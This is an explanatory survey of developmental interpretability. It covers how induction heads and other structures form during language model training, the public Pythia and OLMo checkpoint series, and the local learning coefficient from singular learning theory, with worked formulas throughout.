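# How the internal structure of language models develops during training

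## Why study a language model while it is being trained

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT writes its answers by using these probabilities to choose one piece at a time. Engineers choose the network's layout, fill it with random numbers, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers on a very large body of text. This training produces organised mechanisms that no one designed, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what they compute.

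Most researchers who study the internal structure of language models examine finished models. A smaller group examines the same model at many points during training, to find out when each part forms and what the model can do before and after. Some of them call this work developmental interpretability and compare it to embryology. They are interested in its use for AI safety because, if a dangerous ability has an identifiable beginning inside the network, developers might catch it before the model goes into use.

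### Training, loss and checkpoints

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, gives the context "I like my coffee with cream and", after which a good model should find "sugar" likely. Training needs a number for how wrong a prediction was. That number is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

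$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{next token})$$

A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and certainty gives zero.

The adjustable numbers in the network are its weights. Much of this research uses Pythia, a family of open models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). An untrained model has no information about which tokens are common. If it spreads its probability evenly over 50,304 outputs, the number *Learning to Read Out* (2026) lists for two of the smaller Pythia models, its loss is about 10.8.

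In each training step, the model predicts every token in a batch of text, and the training program averages the loss. The program then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce that average, and moves all the weights slightly in those directions. A Pythia step covers 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens each, or about 2.1 million tokens, and a full run takes 143,000 steps and about 300 billion tokens. This long first phase is called pretraining. Shorter phases of fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, then turn the text predictor into an assistant.

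A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. Researchers can load and run it like any other model, so a series of checkpoints lets them repeat the same experiment on the same network at different stages of training.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and for each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

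$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention part of that layer has added its output.

The attention part consists of several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head compares a "query" computed from the current token with a "key" computed from each token up to and including the current one, and turns the matches into proportions that sum to one. It then mixes information from those tokens in those proportions and adds the result to the stream. The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the information already at each token separately. Because every component adds its output to the stream, researchers can ask what any single component contributed.

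A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known circuit ends in an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablation, in which they remove a component, for instance by setting its output to zero, and measure what the model can no longer do.

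### How a finished model can mislead

A finished image classifier may contain a neuron, a single unit of the network, that responds strongly to cats and to little else, but this doesn't show that the network needs the neuron to recognise cats. When researchers kept such selective neurons from developing during training, performance improved, as Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models train, recounts in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, cite the later explanation that these neurons are left over from early training.

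Saphra had made the general argument two years earlier, in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023). Her title refers to methods that use only a model's final state, not how it developed. She draws on evolutionary biology to show how a structure can exist without doing the job it seems to do. It may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect, like junk DNA. It may also have mattered mainly because something later depended on it, as the complex eye depended on light sensing.

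In one example from her own work, her co-authors had trained text classifiers repeatedly, changing only the seed, which determines the random initial weights and data order. The results fell into clusters that generalised differently. The team suspected that the runs had settled in separate basins of the loss landscape, which is the loss viewed as a function of all the weights. But the finished models were equally consistent with a less interesting explanation, that one cluster might hold slow runs that would join the other with more training. Checkpoints helped to distinguish between these explanations. Models near the centre of a cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on, although some other models did move to the better cluster.

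Ablating parts of the finished model does not settle such questions either. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that if switching off a neuron ruins a model's French, the neuron may simply interact strongly with the rest of the network. Barez and colleagues add that ablating an induction head in the final model shows only that the behaviour depends on it at that checkpoint. To find out whether the circuit's formation gave the model the ability, researchers have to interfere with that formation.

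A component's role can also change during training. Biderman and colleagues complain in a position paper that most circuit studies cover one model at one checkpoint. Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed circuits across checkpoints and model sizes, and found that the overall mechanism stayed the same while the components that carried it out changed considerably. A description of what a specific neuron does at one checkpoint may therefore be wrong at another.

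The first checkpoint, whose weights are still random, is a useful control. Saliency maps, which highlight the inputs that influenced an output, yield plausible interpretations even of networks that have learned nothing. So do sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. A pattern that a method finds in this checkpoint cannot be evidence of learned mechanisms, and may instead come from the input data or the researcher's expectations.

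Developers who find a bad behaviour in a finished model usually train it away or filter it out. In the same paper, Biderman and colleagues compare this to film-makers who leave problems on set to "fix it in post". They call for a science that would let developers do three increasingly difficult things: predict a property of a model before the run ends, redirect a run that is going wrong, and design training so that it reliably produces a chosen property. Prediction already works well for the loss, because scaling laws forecast its final value from model size and computing budget, but it does not work well for most other properties.

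Two of the objections the paper answers have some merit: engineers have made enormous progress without a theory of training, and companies under pressure to release a model cannot wait for one. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term patches are often necessary, but reply that patches fail in ways nobody can anticipate, as jailbreaks show. That is a good reason to want a theory, but it is not evidence that one is achievable. The selective neurons were successfully explained, but only after the fact. According to Barez and colleagues, the same is true of nearly all the cases in which an internal change came before a change in behaviour.

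In her essay in The Gradient, Saphra grants that some statements about a model don't require studying its training, for example that a neuron activates when a certain property is present. She also says that observing training cannot by itself establish causes. She recommends running the same analysis on several intermediate checkpoints, since this takes little extra work.

### The 2023 proposal and its bet

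Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, turned this sort of advice into a research programme. Their post grew out of a meeting between AI alignment researchers and specialists in singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe. They credit Saphra with much the same idea, but add an emphasis on phase transitions, which are qualitative changes that happen over a short stretch of training.

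Proponents hope that enough of a network's structure forms in such transitions for researchers to organise their work around them, though they don't claim that all of it does. If so, researchers can study a network one change at a time instead of analysing the whole finished system at once. They hope to detect when a structural change happens and trace it to a subset of the weights, so that safety evaluators know when and where to look. In the best case, developers could stop a run or prevent a dangerous capability from forming. John Wentworth, commenting on the post, thought this undersold the idea. He argued that transitions are the most important moments for safety because observers can extrapolate from the slow changes between them but can't predict what happens at a transition.

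Singular learning theory, the mathematics behind the programme, describes an ideal learner that keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights. This distribution can jump from one region to another as data accumulate. Actual training moves a single set of weights, but Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that most of the sudden changes reported in training are also transitions in the theory's sense, because the shape of the loss landscape governs both. In a later review of the post, Vanessa Kosoy called the agenda one of the most interesting in alignment, but listed the relation between the ideal learner and real training as missing from the theory. She would also have centred the agenda on generalisation, whether or not it involves phase transitions.

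The post describes four ways the approach could fail. Transitions might account for only a small fraction of the important structure. They might happen almost constantly, so that nobody could sort them. Each one might involve most of the network. Even if the structures do form in transitions, they might not together explain the finished model. Timaeus, a research organisation founded later in 2023 to pursue this programme along with singular learning theory, said the strongest criticism it knew of was that the frequency of transitions was unknown.

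### The public checkpoint series

Studying a model during training depends on checkpoints that outsiders can download. The Pythia suite has models of eight sizes, each trained once on the original text collection and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Within each version, every size saw the same data in the same order. The developers saved 154 checkpoints of each model: at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. The Pythia paper lists the fewest checkpoints available at the time for any model in each of three other suites: 30 for GPT-Neo, 8 for BLOOM and 2 for OPT.

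Pythia users can also reconstruct exactly which text the model saw at each training step. The Pythia team used this to test whether a model is more likely to memorise passages that come late in training. They initially found no such effect, but later work with better methods did.

AI2, a non-profit research institute, releases the other main series, OLMo. In its code repository, *OLMo*, AI2 promises checkpoints "at minimum every 1000 training steps". Early in training, a great deal can happen in 1,000 steps. In the models where induction heads were first found, the heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which at Pythia's batch size is about step 1,190 to step 2,380. If the heads formed on the same schedule in Pythia models, only one of the 154 checkpoints, the one at step 2,000, would fall in that window. *Learning to Read Out* therefore takes 20 of its 32 Pythia checkpoints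 from before step 10,000, the first 7% of the run. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) takes 12 of 27 from the first 1,000 steps.

AI2 later filled a gap in one model's early checkpoints with *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, which reruns the start of pretraining from the same initial weights and saves extra checkpoints. Training on this hardware is not fully deterministic, so the rerun is not an exact replay, and AI2 warns that performance may differ slightly. Researchers can compare the two runs at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000.

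Wider spacing between checkpoints matters less for studying slower changes. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) samples OLMo, Pythia and two models from the LLM360 project roughly every 20 billion tokens to compare when skills appear. Checkpoints that far apart could miss the entire period in which induction heads form.

Repeated runs are also needed because a single run cannot show which events depend on its random seed. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses PolyPythia, which adds nine seeds for each of five small model sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. The paper also uses two sizes of retrained GPT-2, with five seeds each.

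The leading commercial laboratories do not appear to release anything comparable. *Olmo 3* (2025) distinguishes "open-weights" models, whose developers publish only the final checkpoint, from fully open ones such as Olmo, Marin and Apertus, whose developers also document the stages in between. Saphra said in 2025 that even companies that give some access to a model's internals rarely share intermediate checkpoints. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes its 16-billion-weight model as fully open and announces checkpoints from every major training stage, but the 2026 studies of pretraining named above still rely mainly on Pythia and OLMo. Outsiders therefore learn about development from models far smaller than the ones that cause most of the safety concern.

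### Behaviour, internal structure and geometry

Researchers measure three different things across checkpoints, and a "phase transition" can mean a sudden change in any of them.

Anyone can measure a model's behaviour from its outputs or from how well its responses match human judgements. Trott and a co-author studied when Pythia models begin to separate the senses of an ambiguous word, for example by representing the "lamb" in "marinated lamb" as closer to "roasted lamb" than to "friendly lamb". At each checkpoint, they compared the similarity of the model's representations with human ratings. The match began to improve rather sharply at around step 1,000. Jumps in behaviour need careful interpretation because the scoring rule can create them. If only exactly correct answers count, a steady rise in the probability of the right answer can look like a sudden new ability.

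In the smallest Pythia model, Trott tracked how strongly each head in one layer attended from "lamb" back to "marinated". Two of the four heads came to attend strongly, and their attention rose as the model got better at telling word senses apart. The two researchers then ablated the heads at every checkpoint. Early in training this had no effect, as expected, because the model could not yet tell the senses apart. Later it made the model worse at doing so but never removed the ability entirely. In larger models, other heads seemed to do some of the same work.

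The geometry of the loss landscape is the least intuitive of the three. A researcher can train two copies of a checkpoint with the data in different random orders, then measure the loss along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. If the loss rises in the middle, the copies ended in different basins. Frankle and colleagues (2020), whose experiment Barez and colleagues describe, found that copies made early in training may end in different basins, while copies made later tend to end in the same one. The measure most closely tied to developmental interpretability is the local learning coefficient, which estimates how freely the weights near a solution can vary without changing the loss.

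## How induction heads form

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that language models of very different sizes all change abruptly early in training, and that induction heads form during this change. They believed their account was the first to explain a phase transition in machine learning by the circuits involved. Later work has complicated that account, including how abrupt the change is and how much the heads matter afterwards, but its description of the basic circuit has held up well.

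### The circuit on a short sequence

In the sequence A B C A B ?, an example from Barez and colleagues, each letter is a token. The model should predict C next, because C followed B earlier. The letters could stand for any tokens, so the model has to get the answer from the sequence itself rather than from a table of common word pairs.

When B was followed by C earlier in the text and B appears again, two attention heads in different layers work together to predict C. A previous-token head in the earlier layer attends from each token to the one just before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream, so the stream at C carries the information "preceded by B". The induction head, in the later layer, computes its query from the current token, B, and its keys from streams that contain this information about preceding tokens. The query for B matches the key at C, so the induction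 head attends to C, without needing to attend to the earlier B, and raises the probability that C comes next.

In this arrangement, which researchers call K-composition, the output of one head becomes part of the key (the K) that another head uses. The circuit needs two layers because a head calculates its attention from the two positions it is comparing, and without the earlier head's mark, nothing at C would show which token came before it. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another method in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous B and copies its position, and the induction head then shifts that position forward by one.

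Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a test of this account in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. His group took small two-layer models and replaced each head's attention with an idealised version. For the previous-token head, perfect previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by removing the head. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered about 65%, and a rule that also matched on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. Even in these small models, about a quarter of the induction head's contribution remained unexplained.

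### Scoring the heads and the model

A large model has hundreds of heads, so researchers need a score they can compute for each one. They generate a random sequence of $n$ tokens, usually 50, and repeat it once. The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head pays, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed its first occurrence:

$$\text{PS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha(x_i \to x_{i-n+1})$$

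Here $\alpha$ is the share of attention from one token to another. In the sequence A B C A B C, $n$ is 3. If a head gives 0.9 of its attention from the second A to the first B, 0.8 from the second B to the first C, and 0.7 from the second C to the second A, its score is the average, 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.2 on this sequence, and about 0.01 when $n$ is 50, the usual length.

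Prefix matching concerns only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also require copying, meaning that the head's output makes the attended token more likely. Both tests use random text, but heads that pass them can do more than literal copying on real text. In a model with 13 billion weights, the team found a head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 that helped translate between English, French and German by attending to the word in the other language whose translation should come next.

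The in-context learning score is calculated for the whole model. It is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. If the loss is 2.8 at token 50 and 2.4 at token 500, the score is −0.4, which means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50, on a geometric average. A more negative score means the model benefits more from the extra context. The positions 50 and 500 are somewhat arbitrary, but the team reached the same conclusions with others.

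### The change Anthropic found in 2022

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers, each trained once. Twelve were small models with one to six layers and 200 checkpoints each, and half of these had no MLPs. Six were larger, with 13 million to 13 billion weights. The rest were variants of the small models.

Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the gain from context rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. Prefix-matching scores jumped in the same window, so the models' internal structure changed along with their behaviour. The training loss also showed a small bump, the only place where its decline did not steadily slow down. In the larger models, these changes were complete within the first 1–2% of training. One-layer models, which cannot form the circuit, had no bump and never gained much from context.

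Individual predictions also changed as expected. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys" when the phrase had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

The gain ended up at about 0.4 whatever the model's size. Larger models predict better at every position, but they get most of their advantage in the first ten tokens of a text. After that, large and small models improve by about the same amount.

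The timing matches closely, but the evidence has two weaknesses. First, all models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order. Second, the evidence for a sudden change is much stronger in the small models than in the larger ones. The team saved checkpoints of the larger models only when the number of steps had doubled, so the four smallest of those models have just one checkpoint inside the window, at about 4.3 billion tokens. The paper acknowledges that this makes the shape of their curves hard to judge.

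Ablations were the original paper's strongest evidence for what induction heads do. In small models without MLPs, removing the heads took away almost all of the gain from context. The paper described the result in small models with MLPs as only suggestive, and it included no ablations of larger models.

### Changing when the circuit can form

To test whether the circuit's formation produced the ability, Olsson and colleagues made the circuit easier to form and checked whether the ability moved with it. They did this with a "smeared key", in which each head mixes the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

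$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

The number $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1, and each head learns its own value during training. In the sequence A B C A B ?, the key at C now contains some of B's key, so a single head can match the current B to C without a previous-token head.

If induction heads drive the improvement, one-layer models with smeared keys should show it, and deeper models might show it sooner. One-layer models did gain the in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and two-layer models gained it earlier than before. An ablation could not have shown this. Removing a component may hurt a trained model only because other parts have come to depend on it, and in that case making the component available earlier would not necessarily make the ability appear earlier.

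The published curves for this experiment cover only one- and two-layer models. Smeared keys could also help any other mechanism that uses the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the jump and that larger models might have others. Larger models have more heads, and other circuits that combine heads across layers might form at the same time and account for more of the improvement.

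### How sudden is the change?

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied the jump in a much simpler setting. They trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on short sequences. Each sequence contained a picture of a handwritten character and its label, a second picture and label, and then a repeat of one of the two characters, which the model had to label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the model could not memorise them. For a long time it guessed between the two labels and was right half the time. Then the loss fell suddenly and accuracy reached 99.99%.

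All eight heads in the second layer developed some induction behaviour, and their effects were additive and highly redundant. Accuracy was about 98% with the strongest head ablated, and also with only that head left in the layer. Ablating any one of the weaker heads had almost no effect, so a researcher who ablated heads one at a time might wrongly conclude that most of them did nothing.

The team also trained models with only one active head in the second layer, and these still showed the jump, but later. The extra heads therefore sped up learning, but the jump did not come from many gradual contributions adding up.

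That shape seems to come from parts that multiply each other's effects. Suppose training has to find three numbers whose product is 1, with a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. The gradient for $a$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -(1-abc)\,bc$$

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this gradient is about −0.01, so $a$ hardly changes, and the same is true of $b$ and $c$. As they grow, each one speeds up the growth of the others, and the loss drops quickly after a long plateau. If $b$ and $c$ are instead fixed at 1 from the start, the gradient for $a$ starts at −0.9, and $a$ moves toward its target with no plateau. Singh and colleagues used a version of this toy model with vectors in place of single numbers.

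They looked for the corresponding parts of the real circuit by "clamping", or supplying part of the finished computation throughout training while the model learned the rest. When they supplied perfect previous-token attention, the jump kept much the same shape. When they supplied everything the first layer contributes, the jump became much sharper, lasting about 75,000 training iterations instead of 200,000. The loss declined smoothly when the model had to learn only to copy the label to the output. The decline was also much smoother when the model had to learn only to match the query to the right key. The team concluded that three parts interact: the first layer's marking of the previous token, the matching, and the copying.

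Copying sometimes determined when the jump happened here, although earlier work had mostly treated it as the easy part. The jump came later when there were more possible labels, which made copying, but not matching, take much longer to learn. It also came later when there were more kinds of character, because matching then took longer to learn, while copying was unaffected.

So the jump in behaviour is real, but it doesn't require any single part of the circuit to be hard to learn or to appear suddenly. Clamping shows how each part would develop if the others were already there, which limits its use as an early warning. In an ordinary run, all the parts start out weak and slow one another's development, so there may be little to see until shortly before the jump.

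Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found a similarly compact description using a modified transformer and a minimal task. They proved that training in this setting stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and found in experiments that three of these account for the emergence of an induction head. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* gives another reason for a delay. Its models had to estimate, from the context alone, how likely each symbol was to follow any other. They began by predicting all symbols equally, then learned which ones were common in the context, and only later switched rapidly to using pairs of consecutive symbols. The paper presents evidence that the simpler solution, which already works fairly well, delayed the better one.

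### What sets the timing in real text

A fixed window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens turns out not to be a general rule. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on ordinary web text with different batch sizes (the number of passages per training step, $B$) and context sizes (the number of tokens per passage, $C$). They took the emergence point to be where the best prefix-matching score first turns upwards. The number of tokens the model has seen by then, $N$, followed

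$$N = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000$$

Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion weights, made no significant difference to when induction heads formed. Doubling the batch size means the heads take about 55% more tokens to form, but about 23% fewer training steps. Each step is more informative with the larger batch, but less than twice as informative.

Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, though this is slightly inflated because batch size and context size enter into both numbers. Researchers can still use the equation to help choose checkpoints. For Pythia models, it predicts that induction heads start to form after about 820 million tokens, near step 390. This is well before the 2022 window and between the saved checkpoints at steps 256 and 512. OLMo's first regular checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, so Aoyama and colleagues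 judged the series unsuitable for studying this event.

The equation is less accurate for the small Anthropic models that started the discussion. They were trained with about a million tokens per step and contexts of 8,192 tokens, so the equation predicts that induction heads emerge before 0.4 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues cite a range of 1 to 3 billion from the 2022 paper. The contexts were longer than any in their main experiments, and Anthropic raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which might explain some of the difference. Batch and context size are probably not the only settings that matter.

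The training text affects whether induction heads form. On web text, models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never developed them, presumably because so little repeats in such short passages. The architecture does not impose this limit. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, reported in another comment on the 2022 paper that models easily learned induction on synthetic data with a context of four tokens.

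To find out what kind of repetition matters, Aoyama and colleagues generated text from the word-pair statistics of real English, varying how often a token recurs (frequency) and how often the same token then follows it again (reliability). Across 60 models, reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. At a frequency of 0.1, induction heads formed at every reliability tested except 0.1 and 0.2. At a reliability of 0.1, they never formed, however often tokens recurred. This makes sense because copying what came next last time only reduces the loss if it tends to come next again. The results also suggest that developers could speed up or block the circuit's formation through their choice of data.

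However, repetition alone was not enough for induction heads to form. In another experiment with artificial languages, the team made each token independent of the previous one, except for the repetitions they had added. Judged by the prefix-matching score, no induction heads formed even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9, although other measures showed partial induction-like behaviour.

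Findings on the effect of context length appear to conflict. In the minimal task of Muşat and colleagues, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, but on web text, the heads emerge after fewer training steps when contexts are longer. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another synthetic study. Longer contexts make it harder to find the right earlier token, but in natural text they also supply more repetitions and more tokens per step, and these benefits seem to outweigh the added difficulty.

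### What becomes of induction heads

Existing induction heads can be copied into other parts of a model. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion weights that started with four layers and grew deeper during training by duplicating layers. Early additions briefly disrupted prefix matching. The twelve strongest induction heads in the final model all descended from four heads in the original layers.

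In other settings, in-context learning fades. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained models on synthetic data where they could succeed either by using the examples in the context or by storing the answers in their weights. The models first learned to use the context, but with further training they lost this ability and relied on stored answers, while the training loss kept falling. This happened across a range of model sizes and datasets. Unlike this synthetic data, much natural text can't be memorised in advance, and in the 2022 models the in-context learning score stayed level to the end of training.

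The mechanism behind a score can still change while the score stays level, as Olsson and colleagues pointed out. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) reports such a change. It compares induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of a task. If a prompt lists words with their opposites, for example, such a head can carry something like "give the opposite". To identify function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt recorded each head's average output on normal prompts for a task, inserted it into prompts whose answers they had shuffled, and measured how much more likely the correct answer became.

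They then ablated the strongest heads of each kind and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt. Removing function-vector heads seriously hurt performance. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads hurt performance about as little as removing random heads. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally, so a researcher who studied only small models could easily have missed the difference.

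This doesn't overturn the 2022 result, because "in-context learning" means different things in the two papers. Yin and Steinhardt count correct answers after worked examples, whereas the 2022 in-context learning score compares losses at two positions in ordinary text. When they measured the difference in loss instead, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million weights, though the gap shrank as the models grew. Their result on worked examples does weaken the broader 2022 hypothesis that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in large models, if in-context learning includes learning a task from examples.

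Induction heads appear significantly earlier in training than function-vector heads. Many function-vector heads start with high induction scores, which fall as their function-vector scores rise, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the other direction. They speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. Checkpoints alone can't establish this, so someone would have to intervene, as with the smeared key, for instance by preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function-vector heads still appear.

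## Five training stages found from the shape of the loss landscape

Researchers can use prefix-matching scores to find induction heads only because they already know what an induction head does. To detect changes they haven't thought to look for, they need a measurement that doesn't depend on knowing the mechanism. One candidate is the local learning coefficient, a measure of the loss landscape's shape that comes from singular learning theory. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked this quantity while a small language model trained and used the plateaus in its curve to divide the run into five stages. They found changes in the model's structure or behaviour in the first four stages, but no significant change in the last.

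### Degeneracy and the local learning coefficient

Suppose a network uses two of its weights, $a$ and $b$, only through their product. Changes that preserve the product, such as doubling $a$ and halving $b$, don't affect the predictions, so a curve of weight settings has the same loss. Degeneracy is the extent to which weights can vary near a solution without changing the loss.

The local learning coefficient (LLC), which Lau, Furman and colleagues introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), measures degeneracy through volume. Take all the weight settings near a solution $w^*$ whose loss is no more than a small tolerance $\epsilon$ above the loss at $w^*$. These settings fill a region with volume $V(\epsilon)$. The region shrinks as the tolerance shrinks, and the LLC, written $\lambda$, is the exponent that describes how fast:

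$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and the multiplicity $m$ is a whole number that adds a slower logarithmic correction. In the simplest cases, $m$ is 1 and this correction disappears.

With a single weight, the volume is the length of an interval. If the loss is $w^2$, it stays within the tolerance $\epsilon$ when $w$ is between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, the interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, so the LLC is 1/4. Reducing the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.000001 shortens the first interval by a factor of 100, from 0.2 to 0.002, but the second only by a factor of 10, from about 0.63 to 0.063. The $w^4$ solution is more degenerate and has a lower LLC because the weight can vary more at small tolerances.

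When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight, their contributions to the LLC add up. For example, the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^4 + w_3^4$ has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing. For a model with $d$ weights, the LLC reaches its maximum, $d/2$, when the loss is quadratic in every direction. Researchers therefore also treat the LLC as a measure of complexity, equal to roughly half the number of weights the model effectively uses.

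Curvature is a more familiar way to describe a minimum. Researchers calculate it from the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss. The second derivative of $w^4$ is $12w^2$, which is zero at $w = 0$, and the second derivative of a constant is also zero. At that point, the Hessian is therefore the same for a weight that contributes 1/4 to the LLC as for one that has no effect on the loss.

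Curvature can also change without changing the LLC. The function $100w^2$ has a hundred times the second derivative of $w^2$, and its low-loss interval is ten times shorter at every tolerance. But as the tolerance falls, both intervals shrink by the same proportion, so both losses have an LLC of 1/2. Hoogland and colleagues therefore advise against picturing the LLC as the width of a basin. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) cites a more general proof by Lau and colleagues that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates near the solution.

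### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can directly measure a volume in millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead proposed perturbing the weights at random, in a controlled way, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. In the notation of *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which applies the method to transformers, the perturbed weights come from the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right\}$$

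and the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right)$$

$L_n$ is the average loss over $n$ samples of data, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the perturbed weights. A larger inverse temperature $\beta$ makes high-loss weights less likely. A larger $\gamma$ keeps the perturbed weights closer to $w^*$.

The one-weight examples show why this works. Without the $\gamma$ term, a loss of $w^2$ gives a bell curve with variance $1/(2n\beta)$. The average loss is therefore also $1/(2n\beta)$, and multiplying it by $n\beta$ gives 1/2. For $w^4$, the average loss is $1/(4n\beta)$, which gives 1/4. In both cases the estimate equals the exponent from the volume definition.

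In a real network, researchers draw the perturbed weights with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles training with added noise:

1. Start at the weights of the checkpoint, $w^*$.
2. Draw a batch of $m$ passages and calculate the gradient of its loss, as in an ordinary training step.
3. Move the weights slightly downhill and slightly back towards $w^*$, then add random noise to each weight. With step size $\eta$, the update is

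$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{2}\left[n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w) + \gamma\,(w - w^*)\right] + \mathcal{N}(0,\eta)$$

4. Record the loss on the batch and go back to step 2.
5. After enough steps, average the recorded losses, subtract the loss at the checkpoint, and multiply by $n\beta$.

At each checkpoint of their language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 independent chains of 200 steps, with 100 passages per batch. They reused the same batches and noise at every checkpoint, which made the curve smoother without changing its overall shape. Estimating the whole curve took about 200 hours on one GPU, while training the model took about 6. Repeat runs with fewer chains were much faster, with about 2 hours of LLC estimation for 1.5 hours of training on Google's TPU chips.

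### Why the preferred solution can change

The LLC is relevant to learning because of a formula that Watanabe proved for singular learning theory's ideal learner. This learner is Bayesian: its distribution over weights starts as $\varphi$, and it updates that distribution as data arrive. For a region $B$ around a solution $w^*$, the free energy is

$$F_n = -\log \int_B e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw \;\approx\; nL_n(w^*) + \lambda(w^*)\log n$$

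The learner gives the region more probability when its free energy is lower. The first term of the free energy is the loss multiplied by the number of samples. The second is a penalty for complexity, which grows much more slowly with the number of samples.

For example, a more accurate solution might have a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one's but an LLC 10 higher. In the accurate solution's free energy, the first term is then lower by $0.01n$ and the second is higher by $10\log n$. These differences are equal when $n = 1{,}000 \log n$, at about $n = 9{,}100$. The accurate solution has the lower free energy only with more samples than that.

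The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. At 8,000 samples, the simple solution is about 19,000 times as probable as the accurate one, but at 10,000 the accurate solution is about 2,700 times as probable. If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower LLC is more probable at any sample size large enough for the approximation to hold.

These odds leave out the smaller terms in the full formula. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) applies the theory to learning short programs. It predicts that some of those terms will matter in that setting and treats the LLC as a starting point for the theory.

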